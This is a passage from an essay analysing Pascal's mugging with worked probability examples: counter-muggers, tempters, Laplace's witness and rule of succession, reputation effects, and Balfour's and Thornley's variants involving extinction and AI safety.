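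Briggs is right that a probability with no evidence behind it is no use to Pascal. But Pascal observes a man making an extraordinary offer, and "This guy is a lunatic" is an inference from that, though an extremely likely one. In the running example, the chance that the man is neither a prankster nor a lunatic is about 10^−27, and the mugger's argument relies only on that chance. Briggs himself allows in passing that the probability might only be close to 0, depending on how Pascal phrases his evidence, and with stakes this large that would lead to the opposite decision from a probability of exactly 0.

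Thinking of K is little or no evidence for K, because you thought of it to answer the mugger, and you would have wanted an answer whether or not K existed. A commenter suggested that even the thought of typing QWERTYUIOP to destroy the world might be some evidence, since whoever operates the simulation could have inserted it into your mind. By that standard, perhaps k should rise by a minute amount, but it would need to rise a thousandfold to restore the tie.

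### A small change and an even balance

Another objection is that the mugger hasn't told you anything new. In the discussion beneath *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, the reader Kindly remarks that everybody could already assign a probability to the mugger torturing a "kajillion Matrix people", and asks whether it changes much if he makes "a bunch of cheap and familiar statements" about doing so unless you pay him $5.

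Another commenter replied that the change needn't be significant by any ordinary standard, because even a change of 1 in a googolplex, multiplied by a difference of 3^^^3 units, would dominate the decision. Kindly answered that so small a change decides what you should do only if your probabilities were already balanced to within 1 in a googolplex before the mugger spoke. The other commenter then admitted misunderstanding Kindly.

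A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* reached a similar conclusion by treating payment to muggers as a religious ritual. A sufficiently clever machine would have considered such rituals long before anyone mugged it, and it has no reason to assign them an expected value of exactly zero. Either it is "already religious" and was prepared to pay anyway, or it isn't and a mugging is unlikely to convert it.

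To see how this works, suppose that you began with k at 2 × 10^−27 and m at 10^−30. The meeting raises m a thousandfold, to 10^−27, but it is still only half of k. At a stake of 10^30, paying is worth

1,000 − 2,000 − 5 = −1,005 units,

so you refuse, as you would have done before. Now suppose instead that k was 10^−30 and m was already 10^−28. Paying was worth 100 − 1 − 5 = 94 units on your prior probabilities alone, and all the meeting does is increase the figure. The threat changes your decision only when K starts out at least about as probable as M, and by a smaller factor than the likelihood ratio.

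A complexity prior shows roughly how close the balance has to be. Each extra binary digit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten digits make a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 can therefore overcome a head start of nine digits for K, but not ten. If the ratio is 1.001, a single digit is enough to keep K ahead. Yudkowsky's claim that no evidence is weak enough to ignore is therefore true for hypotheses that are exactly balanced, but if they differ by even one digit, the evidence has to be strong enough to double the odds.

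Kindly's objection seriously weakens the claim that a few words from a stranger must determine the decisions of any expected utility maximizer. But somebody who keeps the money because M and K *exactly* cancel can't use it, since the slightest evidence would then tip her decision. To use Kindly's argument, she would have to say that K was more probable than M all along, and by a larger factor than the likelihood ratio. She would need some reason to think that beings who punish payment are more likely than beings who punish refusal. She would also have to accept that her choice already depended on tiny probabilities of vast harm with no mugger present.

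### When the counter-mugger turns up

This changes if a second man steps forward and says he will cause a terrible loss if you pay the first, because you have now met both of them. If you think they are equally likely to have the power and to use it as they say, the probability of the counter-mugger's claim rises from 10^−30 to 10^−27, just as M's did, and having met the mugger is no longer a reason to pay him.

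The unseen counter-mugger, K, was a reversed copy of M, so his stake was automatically V. A real person can name any stake he likes. Write V₂ for his, and k₂ for the probability of his claim. The net value of paying the mugger becomes

mV − k₂V₂ − c,

leaving out the unseen beings, who would change the totals below by about 0.1% at most. For the two threats to cancel, mV has to equal k₂V₂. If the men are equally credible, that means that their stakes have to be equal as well. When the mugger threatens 10^30 and the counter-mugger threatens ten times as much, paying is worth

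1,000 − 10,000 − 5 = −9,005 units.

You should refuse, then, but the mugger is still standing there and can revise his threat. Here is how the bidding might go, with both claims held at 10^−27:

| Latest move | Mugger's stake | Counter-mugger's stake | Net value of paying the mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-mugger matches the threat | 10^30 | 10^30 | −5 |
| Counter-mugger raises it tenfold | 10^30 | 10^31 | −9,005 |
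| Mugger raises his a hundredfold | 10^32 | 10^31 | 89,995 |
| Counter-mugger raises his a hundredfold | 10^32 | 10^33 | −900,005 |

An expected utility maximizer that keeps both probabilities fixed still refuses after the tenfold raise but changes its mind at each hundredfold raise, although neither man has produced new evidence of his powers. The outcome depends on who names the last number, as in Baumann's Very Simple Game. This is a strange way to decide what to do with five dollars, and it isn't what people meant when they said that the two threats cancel.

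A commenter in the thread beneath *Pascal's Mugging* made the counter-threat, announcing that he was "hereby anti-mugging you all" and that if anyone gave in to a Pascal's mugging, he would do something much worse than whatever the mugger had threatened. Anyone who has read the comment has therefore met a counter-mugger, at least in writing. Another commenter replied that the threat wouldn't work because it was generic and sounded half-hearted, and because the anti-mugger had no obvious way of hearing about the muggings. The second commenter added that the anti-mugger was so much less credible than a mugger who is there in person that he would need a ridiculously large factor in place of "much". The anti-mugger answered that his "much" was too big for the notation available, and that he had his ways of finding out about muggings.

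Meeting one mugger may also lead you to expect others who want the same five dollars. One commenter planned to tell the mugger that he must keep his money for a second mugger with an extra arrow in his threat, whose arrival was "much more probable now that you have shown up". A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* similarly wondered about a mugger round the corner who would offer 4^^^4 units for your last $5. Suppose the chance of such a rival is 1%, that he will be just as credible, and that his stake will be 10^33. Keeping the money for him is worth

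0.01 × 10^−27 × 10^33 = 10,000 units,

compared with about 1,000 for giving it to the man in front of you. When the rival comes, you can say the same to him about a third mugger. At that point it is no longer obvious that the expected values add up to anything definite.

The calculations for the two men also assumed that the counter-mugger's arrival doesn't change your opinion of the mugger. This is doubtful, because two such men in one street look like friends playing a joke. If the mugger is a prankster, there might be a 1 in 10 chance that somebody nearby will make the opposite threat. If he really has come from outside the Matrix, the chance might be only 1 in 10,000. The second threat is then a thousand times as likely if the first was a prank, so it cancels the entire earlier update and returns m from 10^−27 to 10^−30. The same reasoning applies to the counter-mugger, and either man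 can make up for it by adding three zeros to the number in his threat.

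## Allowing for the mugger's motives

Two men who keep naming larger figures have an obvious motive, since they lose nothing by it and might get what they want. So far, the calculation has allowed for this motive only through the 1 in a million chance that a prankster makes the threat. But the mugger also chose the size of the number, perhaps because he thought it would persuade you to pay. If so, a larger threat might be less believable, or even a sign that paying is more dangerous than refusing.

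### An interested witness

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the effect of such a motive some two centuries ago, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Someone draws one number from an urn of 1,000, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it is 79. If he has no reason to favor 79 when he lies, he will pick it only one time in 999, and the probability that 79 was drawn comes out at 90%. Now suppose that he has a stake in 79 and names it in one out of every nine lies. There are two ways you could hear him announce it:

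79 was drawn, and he tells the truth: 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

79 wasn't drawn, and he lies: 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 111/10,000

The probability that 79 was drawn is now 9 in 120, or 7.5%, up from 0.1% before he spoke. His interest has made him far less believable, but his word is still evidence that 79 was drawn, because he announces that number 90% of the time when it has been drawn and only about 1% of the time when it hasn't.

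Laplace used this result against Pascal's wager, in a version where witnesses report that God promises an infinity of happy lives. He compares them to a man who announces the highest number in an urn, and who would name that number in half of his lies. If the urn holds N numbers and the chance of a lie is q, the probability that he is right is below

1 / (1 + Nq/2).

If q is 1/10, this is less than 20/N. So if the number drawn is the number of happy lives you will get, his announcement is worth fewer than 20 lives in expectation, however large N is.

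Bostrom's Pascal needs a result like this, but this one depends on the urn, where the highest number has a prior probability of only 1/N. The man's testimony multiplies the odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%) whatever N is. If the prior were fixed at 10^−30, like that of the mugger's claim, M, the same testimony would make the claim 18 times as probable. A motive to exaggerate can stop testimony from making up for a low prior, but it doesn't make the prior fall as the stake rises. The prior could still fall for some other reason.

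### A number picked to win

A bolder argument says that a large enough threat makes its own *reverse* the more probable outcome. It has four steps:

1. The larger the number, the more likely it is that the mugger picked it to beat any other threat you might hear.
2. As the number grows, the probability that he picked it for this reason approaches 1.
3. As that probability approaches 1, the probability that his claim is true approaches 0.
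4. Past some point, paying is more likely to bring on the harm than refusing is.

The argument is right that a swindler who knows about expected utility gains by naming a bigger number, whereas someone reporting what he could do would name that amount, whatever its size. If a mugger hands you a number that took a printer ten years to print, you can safely assume he chose it for its size. But a careful mugger can avoid giving himself away by naming an unremarkable figure just above the stake he needs, which in the running example is about 5 × 10^27.

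The probability of his claim also has to fall at least as fast as the stake grows, and the four steps give no reason why it should. Suppose that each time the mugger multiplies his threat by 1,000, you find his claim ten times less probable. Your probability approaches zero, but the expected loss from refusing, mV, grows a hundredfold each time.

Another problem with the third step is that the mugger can choose a number because it is persuasive and still be telling the truth. Someone who wants five dollars and really can kill any number of people has the same reason as a liar to name a persuasive figure. So the choice of number may be no evidence about his powers, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1 and M stays at its prior of 10^−30. In a 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson made the more cautious suggestion of assuming that states of the world in which many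 people are hurt have only a low correlation with what a random person claims he can bring about. This would weaken the mugger's evidence but wouldn't make it count against him.

The threat lowers M below its prior only if people without the power are more likely to make it than beings with the power. The best reason to think they are is that a being with the power would hardly need five dollars. Hiller and Hasan argue in a footnote that, for this reason, someone with transdimensional powers is much less likely to mug Pascal than someone without them. If so, the attempted mugging is evidence against the powers. Suppose a being with the power would make the demand only one time in a billion, while pranksters still make it one time in a million. The likelihood ratio is then 1/1,000, and M falls from 10^−30 to 10^−33.

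A less exotic case shows how much this depends on the guesses. In it, one person among seven billion has a password that can destroy a machine. A stranger says he is that person, refuses to prove it, and demands $20. His demand is evidence that he has the password if even one holder in 1,000 would behave this way, compared with one in a million other people. Without that guess, he seems less likely than a random passer-by to have it, because the real holder could offer some proof and ask for far more than $20.

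The fourth step needs more than doubt about the mugger. A stopped clock gives no information about the time, so you can't use it to conclude that it is some other particular time. Even a habitual liar's statement supports the opposite only when there is a single opposite. Laplace considers a witness who tells the truth four times in ten. If an urn holds two numbers and he announces 1, the probability of 1 falls from 50% to 40%, and 2 becomes the better guess. With three numbers in the urn, the same announcement raises the probability of 1 from 33% to 40%, because his lies are divided between two other numbers.

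The mugger could likewise be lying in several ways. Nearly all the probability that M loses goes to the ordinary explanation that he has no powers and wants five dollars. Learning that he picked his number to win makes this explanation more probable, but it doesn't suggest that anyone will punish you for paying.

The conclusion of the fourth step can still come out true in one situation. If the mugger's request has pushed M down to 10^−33, the unseen counter-mugger, K, is still at about 10^−30, because he hasn't made himself less believable by asking for a wallet. At a stake of 10^30, paying is then worth

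0.001 − 1 − 5 = −5.999 units.

K is now a thousand times as probable as M, but only because M has fallen.

### The tempter

The tempter, T, has the power but will do the reverse of what he says. He is a more serious rival to M than K is, because he would make the same demand as an honest mugger. Doubts about why such a being would bother with five dollars apply to both M and T, so we can set them aside and return to the original figures, where M makes the threat one time in 1,000.

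Give T the same prior as M, 10^−30. A being who means his threat might never mention it, but a tempter has to talk to you or his trap won't work. Suppose, then, that he makes the threat 2 times in 1,000. The posterior probability of T is

(10^−30 × 2 × 10^−3) / 10^−6 = 2 × 10^−27,

which is twice the posterior of M. At V = 10^30, the net value of paying is

(10^−27 − 10^−30 − 2 × 10^−27) × 10^30 − 5 = 1,000 − 1 − 2,000 − 5 = −1,006 units.

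It was 994 without the tempter. You have still met the mugger and not the counter-mugger, which makes M far more probable than K, but you have also met somebody who might be a tempter.

The figure of 2 in 1,000 is a guess, and other guesses give very different answers:

| Chance that a tempter makes this threat | Posterior probability of T | Net value of paying at V = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 2 × 10^−27 | −1,006 |
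| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−27 | −6 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 × 10^−28 | 494 |
| 1 in a million | 10^−30 | 993 |

Whether you should pay depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody has a record of honest muggers and tempters from which to estimate either. Raising the stake makes the decision seem more urgent but no clearer, because it multiplies the difference between the probabilities whichever is larger.

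A commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* says that the mugger's offer draws attention to his own story, but must also promote many other unlikely hypotheses, including that he is an "evil tempter". The commenter doubts that it promotes any of them enough to make the meeting much different from an ordinary day, when the next rock you see might be a superintelligent alien with its own demands. The commenter is right about attention, but attention doesn't change the probabilities. T rises because this threat is more likely to come from a tempter than it is to occur in general, and M rises for the same reason. The rock hasn't asked for anything, so the alien hypothesis is in the same position as K.

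You might think that T is more probable than M because anyone who makes such threats can't be on your side. In one comic song, the devil tells Blaise that it would be infinitely bad to end a song and dance, admits that he is probably lying, and asks whether Blaise can take the chance. Blaise keeps playing, and his ghost is still fiddling in the Paris catacombs. Since the devil is malicious, Blaise should have suspected from his warning that obeying was the real danger. The "presumption of unfriendliness" extends this suspicion to any powerful stranger whose values differ from yours. The presumption is stronger when the stakes are higher, on the grounds that two very different minds are less likely to both welcome a larger consequence.

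But hostility alone doesn't favor T. Someone who just wants people dead can kill them whatever you answer, so your answer only affects who ends up with the five dollars. Someone who wants money should spare the people when you pay, or nobody will pay him again. A tempter needs a more specific motive. He might enjoy making you responsible for the deaths, or be testing whether people give in to threats. But someone testing people could just as easily punish them for being too proud to pay.

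The opposite presumption leads to much the same advice. In Greek myth, Zeus disguises himself as a traveler to see who is hospitable. If beings outside the Matrix are like that, you should treat the mugger with the decency you would show any stranger, which doesn't include obeying him as a god. If you have a reason to carry on as usual whether these beings are friendly or unfriendly, it is hard to believe that either assumption about their motives led to that conclusion.

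There is also a decent case that M is more probable than T. If a robber claimed to have a ray gun or a black hole generator instead of an ordinary gun, you would doubt the weapon more, but you would still think it safer to pay than to refuse. It isn't obvious why this should change when he claims powers from outside the Matrix.

Part of the answer is that a robber's need for money explains why paying him makes you safer. Five simulated dollars are of no obvious use to somebody who can run the simulation, so this explanation gets weaker as his supposed powers grow. But it would be surprising if it left no trace at all, and a trace is enough for the mugger. If T is 1% less probable than M, paying is worth

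1,000 − 1 − 990 − 5 = 4 units

at a stake of 10^30, and 8,995 units at 10^33.

If you decide T is more probable, you also can't safely make a habit of doing the reverse of what muggers ask. A mugger who learns of the habit can get your wallet by threatening to harm you if you hand it over. The devil might likewise use reverse psychology on Blaise. The safest course for Blaise is to ignore the warning and end the dance when he would have ended it anyway. This advice is about how to respond to devils in general, and it doesn't depend on the probability that this one is lying.

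### A reputation for paying

If you pay, other people may hear about it. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal’s Mugging* points out that anyone who can get five dollars out of you this way can change the numbers and ask for ten, then a hundred, then your house, a year of slavery, or control of your mind for the rest of your life. In the running example, without a tempter, someone who wants a house worth 500,000 units only has to threaten about 5 × 10^32. The commenter is sure it would be wrong to give a stranger control of your mind because of his arithmetic, and concludes that giving him the five dollars must be wrong too.

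The mugger could keep collecting money without coming back. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he considers making his deal a standing offer, so that Pascal could wire him 1,000 livres at any time in return for a fantastic number of happy days. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculated that if each $10 buys a one in a quadrillion chance of the reward, a person who starts with all the money in the world and keeps accepting such offers is about 94% likely to run out before getting the reward.

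Most people would take this as a decisive reason to refuse, but an expected utility maximizer also counts the other 6%. If the reward is 1,000 quadrillion happy days, a 6% chance of it is worth 60 quadrillion happy days, so the maximizer would judge it worth spending all the money in the world. The calculation already includes the ruin that alarms the objectors, but that loss is small compared with the expected reward.

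Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) makes the same point in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is preying on expected utility maximizers with unbounded utility functions, and that at this rate he will lose his wallet again tomorrow. "But that's good news!" says Pascal, since every mugging brings him another expected surplus. Arnauld asks whether he would still accept if he committed now to a plan for future muggings. He would, because the plan with the highest expected utility is to accept whenever the promised reward, multiplied by the probability of getting it given how the mugger looks to him, is worth more than the wallet.

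Arnauld then asks Pascal to allow for his own mistakes. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, and that Pascal's guesses about which kind he faces are no better than random. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10^−17. A mugger hears Pascal's guess and offers a reward that would be worth 1.5 wallets if the guess were right. If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the offer is 1.5 × 10^16 happy days, which is worth only about 0.75 of a wallet, so he should refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the offer is 1.5 × 10^20 days, worth about 7,500 wallets, so he should accept. He should therefore turn down the muggers who seem more honest and accept offers from those who seem less honest. Arnauld had hoped to protect him, but allowing for error only changes how large an offer has to be before he should accept it.

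More muggings are less welcome if pranksters are responsible for the increase. Say that your reputation raises the chance of hearing a prank threat from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Without a tempter, the threat is now only about twice as likely if M is true as if it is false. At a stake of 10^30 the first payment was worth 994 units, but the next one is worth

2 − 1 − 5 = −4 units.

Paying one mugger weakens the evidence that the next can offer, though he can again compensate by promising a larger payoff.

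Russell's Pascal also ignores how his plan affects who approaches him. People who want money have little reason to threaten you if they don't expect you to pay. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* therefore claims that the problem disappears if you commit in advance to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. This applies to Yudkowsky's threat but not to Bostrom's promise, which is at least presented as such a trade.

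Even against threats, the commitment has to work on almost everyone. Suppose that a reputation for paying would bring you a million prank demands over your life, costing 5 million units in all. Suppose too that there is a 10^−27 chance of a genuine threat, and that one genuine mugger in 1,000 would carry it out even against somebody who had sworn never to pay. With a stake of 10^30, a lifelong refusal costs

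10^−27 × 10^−3 × 10^30 = 1 unit

in expectation, so you should certainly refuse. With a stake of 10^40, it costs ten billion units, and you would do better to pay everyone who asks. The commenter who feared becoming a puppet got a similar answer. Even launching nuclear missiles that kill billions, someone replied, is nowhere near large enough to compare with any conceivable probability multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives.

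The commenter's better argument is that if you give in to every mugger, you may have nothing left when a real one arrives, or an earlier one may have made you promise not to obey the others. You would then lose V, so what you stand to lose by paying grows with V, and the mugger can't make it negligible by comparison by naming a bigger number. In the extreme case, you give up control of your own decisions and could then be unable to meet any later threat.

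Running out of money is a reason to refuse *this* mugger only if you expect a better use for it later. If all muggers are equally credible and threaten the same loss, five dollars buys the same small reduction in risk whichever of them gets it. The commenter would make an exception for a mugger who appeared out of thin air, which ordinary muggers can't do. Say that there is a one in a million chance that such a man will ever come to you, and that his claim would have a probability of 10^−15. If you have only five dollars left, keeping them for him averts the loss with a probability of

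10^−6 × 10^−15 = 10^−21,

compared with 10^−27 for giving them to the man in front of you. At equal stakes you should keep the money, however large those stakes are. The man in front of you can still win by threatening more than a million times as much as you expect the other to threaten.

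## Using what you knew before the meeting

The figures so far are for a mugger who is a stranger, so his words and his request are the only evidence about him. But you might have dealt with him before, or heard what happened to people who refused other muggers.

### A mugger who keeps his word

A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* suggested that the possibilities cancel only because of the example Yudkowsky chose. Suppose the same man has mugged you before with smaller threats. Sometimes you paid and sometimes you didn't, and he always did what he said he would. This seems to make his much larger threat at least slightly more likely to be true.

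Another reader replied that this "deadbeat pal" would still be enormously more likely to have caught a brain disease that made him lie compulsively than to have acquired "reality-breaking powers" and still want spare change. A third reader pointed out that "enormously higher probability is not 1".

Suppose a mugger has threatened ten times to let down your bicycle tires unless you gave him a dollar. You paid five times and found your tires full, and you refused five times and found them flat. This suggests that paying makes a difference, because you tried both. If you had always paid, you would have seen only full tires, which is also what you would see if he never touched anyone's bicycle.

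Anyone can let down a tire. If an ordinary man who made such threats would also have carried them out, the mugger's ten kept promises are equally likely whether or not he has powers from outside the Matrix. The likelihood ratio is 1, so they are no evidence that he has those powers. To give you such evidence, he would have to do something that ordinary people can't, such as perform a miracle in front of you.

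His record does change how you should take the next thing he says. A stranger with no powers makes the mugger's threat one time in a million. Suppose you are now convinced that this man never makes false threats while he is well, which leaves only the brain disease. If there is a 1 in 100 million chance that he has caught it and come to you with this story, the posterior probability of the mugger's claim, M, is

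(10^−30 × 10^−3) / 10^−8 = 10^−25.

The disease is still about 10^25 times as probable as M. But M is also a hundred times as probable as it would be if a stranger had made the threat. At a stake of 10^30, ignoring the tempter, paying is worth

100,000 − 1 − 5 = 99,994 units,

compared with 994 for the stranger. More kept promises would add little to this, because they don't make brain disease any rarer.

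The record could matter more if you are worried about the tempter, T, who has the power but does the reverse of what he says. When T was twice as probable as M, paying was worth −1,006 units. With the same figures, if a tempter would have had only a 50% chance of keeping each small promise and an honest mugger would have kept them all, each kept promise halves the probability of T. Ten kept promises divide it by 2^10, or 1,024.

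| Promises kept | Posterior probability of T | Net value of paying at V = 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^−27 | −1,006 |
| 1 | 10^−27 | −6 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^−28 | 494 |
| 10 | about 2 × 10^−30 | 992 |

Two promises kept by the mugger are enough to change your decision. They aren't evidence about whether he has any power, but they make it more likely that he would use it as he says if he had it.

A confidence trickster also keeps his small promises. He repays a ten-dollar loan on time so that you will lend him ten thousand. If a tempter is building your trust in the same way, he was certain to keep all ten promises, so the kept promises don't make it any less likely that you are facing a tempter, and paying is still worth −1,006 units.

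You might think that few tempters are so patient. If 1% of them are, the chance that a tempter would have kept all ten promises is

0.01 + (0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.011,

and paying is worth about 972 units. You would need to think that roughly half of all tempters are patient to go on refusing. But a longer record can't get rid of the patient ones. After a thousand kept promises the others have practically disappeared, and the 1% are as probable as they were at the start.

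The mugger's record on tires also may not apply to simulated people. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace expects his witness to lie about the urn as often as he has lied before. This is reasonable if the earlier reports were about similar things and the witness had similar reasons to be honest. The mugger's reasons could be quite different this time. A flat tire shows you that he means what he says, so you are more likely to pay the next day. But one commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* asked whether somebody would really spend resources on causing a harm that he expects you never to be able to verify. If the mugger keeps his word only for the sake of his reputation, he has no reason to keep it when nobody can check.

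### Threats that came to nothing

Suppose you have never met this man, but you know of a million people who refused similar muggers, and nothing happened to any of them. You might naturally conclude that the next threat is negligible.

Laplace had a formula for such cases, known as the rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the probability that it will happen next time as

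(s + 1) / (n + 2).

*The sun always rises?* (2009) quotes Laplace's best-known example. He assumes the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and calculates the odds that it will rise again tomorrow as 1,826,214 to 1.

The rule assumes that before the first trial, you consider every long-run frequency from 0 to 1 equally likely. You can derive the formula by marking a random point on a line from 0 to 1 to represent the unknown frequency of genuine threats. Each mugging is another random point, and the threat is genuine if the point lands to the left of the mark. A million failed threats are a million points to the right of the mark, and together with the mark they divide the line into 1,000,002 gaps. The next point is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, and only one of them is to the left of the mark, so the probability that the next threat is genuine is 1 in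 1,000,002.

That is not nearly low enough to justify keeping your five dollars. If V is 10^30, a one in a million chance of losing it is an expected loss of 10^24 units. You would need about 2 × 10^29 failed threats to bring the probability down to 5/V. Even if a mugger had stopped each of eight billion people once a second since the Big Bang, there would have been only about 3.5 × 10^27 threats.

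The rule makes the mugger far *more* believable than he was without it, when M had a posterior probability of 10^−27, because it gives a probability of 1/2 before any trials. Nobody thinks that the first man to claim powers from outside the Matrix has an even chance of telling the truth. Laplace himself added that the odds of a sunrise are far greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons than a count of past days suggests. Your doubts about the mugger also come mostly from what you know about the world, not from a count of previous muggers.

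If you start from a tiny prior instead, the effect of the failures depends on how common you would expect genuine threats to be if beings with such powers exist. If you would expect half of all threats to be genuine, the chance of a million failures in a row is (1/2)^1,000,000, so the failures practically refute M. But if you would expect only one threat in a trillion to be genuine, the chance of a million failures in a row is 99.9999%, so M becomes only about a millionth less probable. The failures rule out a world where genuine threats are common, but the mugger's argument only requires that this one threat might be genuine.

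The mugger's own failures would count for much more. If he made the same threat last week, you refused, and you know he didn't carry it out, you have good reason to think he won't today. He can say he let you off, but he would need to explain why he is less forgiving now.

It is hard to know that he didn't carry out the threat. Yudkowsky's stranger threatens people in a simulation that runs outside our world. Even if each of the million refusals had killed 3^^^^3 of them, you would see nothing unusual here. You would also see nothing unusual if the threats were empty, so that observation has a likelihood ratio of 1. The results of the million refusals are therefore unknown, and you can't count them as failed threats.

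The promise in Bostrom's version is easier to check, because the person who hands over the wallet is supposed to get the happy days. Pascal could ask people who had already paid the mugger whether they got theirs. If a thousand had paid and none had got even a week of happy days, that would be evidence against the mugger's promise.

The commenter who asked about unverifiable harm suggested restricting the problem to harm you could verify afterwards, and wondered whether the mugger had done anything like this before. With that restriction, failed threats count against him again. A mugger can avoid this by threatening people whom nobody can observe, but then he can't point to any successes either.

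### Small risks with a known mechanism

A one-in-a-million risk would not be negligible in ordinary life, and people who prepare for risks that small would not usually be called victims of a mugging. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and the chance that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash on any particular flight is below one in a million. Pilots still practice engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each takeoff, and few passengers would want a pilot who didn't. Astronomers look for asteroids big enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such a collision is only between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

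Voting can involve even smaller probabilities. In an election with n voters, the chance that your vote decides the result is very roughly 1/n if the race is close. Suppose that the better party would benefit each of ten million people by $100. Your vote then has a one in ten million chance of producing $1 billion in benefits, which is worth $100 in expectation. With a hundred million people, the chance is ten times smaller and the total benefit ten times larger, so your vote is still worth $100. A larger electorate doesn't make voting foolish, because adding people raises the stake as it lowers the probability. When the mugger adds a zero to his number, you have no similar model for working out how the probability changes.

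People know roughly how likely these events are because they can count engine failures, calculate orbits and study past elections. They also know that their precautions help rather than do harm. Practicing for engine failures doesn't cause them, and looking for asteroids with a telescope doesn't attract them. In the notation used for the mugger, m may be tiny, but k and t are much smaller. The same is true of stepping back from a man who might knock you out, as Pascal does in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue. With the mugger's threat, you don't know whether paying helps or does harm.

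Small risks with a known mechanism can also add up. If stepping into the road without looking gives you an 8 in a million chance of serious injury, you will probably not be hurt today. If you do it every day for 50 years, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 14%. It would be a mistake to dismiss the risk each morning because it is so small that day.

These examples suggest a simple reply to the mugger, that his probability of 10^−30 is made up. It is, but a made-up figure could be too low as well as too high. Suppose you think the right number is equally likely to be 10^−20 or 10^−60. The average of the two is about 5 × 10^−21, which is much better for the mugger than 10^−30. (Ignoring such probabilities altogether would mean adopting a different decision rule rather than improving the estimate.) Pointing out the lack of evidence helps you only if you do it for T and K as well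 as for M.

### A mugger with a reading list

A mugger might try to make his threat seem as credible as these other risks. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugger in a pub who tells a descendant of Pascal that humanity will die out unless Pascal buys him a pint. Like his ancestor, this Pascal maximizes expected utility and puts no upper limit on how large a utility can be.

The mugger has brought some academic literature on human extinction. Pascal checks it online and agrees that the Earth could remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any one time, around ten quadrillion people could still be born. The mugger waits until then to tell his story. He says that a secret organization is preparing a plague that will kill everyone, and that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and is the only laboratory close to one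 that would work. He adds that the brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill and that nobody else can buy the pint that would cover it.

Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the rest of the story one in a million. So the chance that the pint will save humanity is

10^−9 × 10^−6 = 10^−15,

and buying it saves an expected

10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

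Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly go extinct later anyway. He puts the chance at 99%, which reduces the expected value to 0.1 lives. The mugger replies that even 0.1 lives is worth 200 days of life, at 20,000 days to a lifetime (the correct figure is 2,000 days), and Pascal buys him the pint.

This mugger has better evidence than Bostrom's mugger, but it mostly concerns the stake. The literature supports the claim that ten quadrillion lives could depend on avoiding extinction. Pascal's only evidence about the brewery is the word of a man in a pub. Pascal's probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million are guesses, like the 10^−30 in the running example.

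Taking the stake from real research also puts the mugger at a disadvantage, because he can't keep raising it. If Pascal decides that his guess of 10^−15 was a million times too high, the pint is worth only 0.002 days, or about three minutes of life, and he could reasonably spend his £2 on something else. If 3^^^^3 lives were at stake, the same correction would make no difference.

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) separates the probability of a disaster from the probability that you can prevent it. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is a "1 in a bajillion" chance that he can, and he reminds you that the result will affect ten bajillion people. When you object that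 this is a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

The 50% risk of hell doesn't help the stranger's case much. Your payment makes a difference only if he has the power and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. If he has the power with probability m, the chance of both is m/2. If the risk of hell were 1%, the chance would be m/100. The higher risk makes your payment 50 times as likely to make a difference, but it doesn't make the stranger more believable.

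Thornley's real subject is whether people who work on AI safety are victims of Pascal's mugging. He thinks one person's chance of helping to avert a catastrophe is large enough that they aren't, though a high probability of catastrophe doesn't settle the question.

In the comments, Thornley agrees that you could replace God's coin with an asteroid on a 50:50 collision course with Earth and the stranger's offer would still be a mugging. But suppose there is also a $5 billion program to deflect the asteroid, which would lower the chance of a collision by ten percentage points, and that every dollar contributes equally. Your five dollars would lower the chance by

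(5 / 5,000,000,000) × 0.1 = 10^−10.

Giving the same five dollars to a stranger whose claim has a probability of 10^−27 would lower the probability of the disaster by half that, or 5 × 10^−28. The disaster would kill the same number of people in both cases.

Another commenter argued that the worry about mugging goes away when many tiny contributions add up to a substantial change. A billion people who each give five dollars to the deflection program can pay for it. If they all give the money to the stranger instead, the chance that he can move the asteroid is still 10^−27, because he either has the power or he doesn't.

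After the pint, Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that the future of humanity will mug him every waking moment, because anything he does might affect the chance of extinction. If Pascal drives to the shop near an important diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with a story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put some future politician in a reckless mood, whereas the first shop's packaging is a calming light blue. The mugger replies, much as Yudkowsky did about the keyboard, that the two stories needn't be equally likely, and that even the smallest difference in probability decides where Pascal should shop.

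Hiller and Hasan reject this conclusion because they think at least some of Balfour's risks are symmetric. They admit that their argument answers him only where that is so. The envoy example shows why it is hard to tell whether a risk is symmetric. Pascal understands how cars collide, so he can reasonably think that driving past the building makes a collision with a diplomat slightly more likely. But to know whether that is bad for humanity, he would also need to know whether the diplomats on that road are more likely to prevent wars or to start them.

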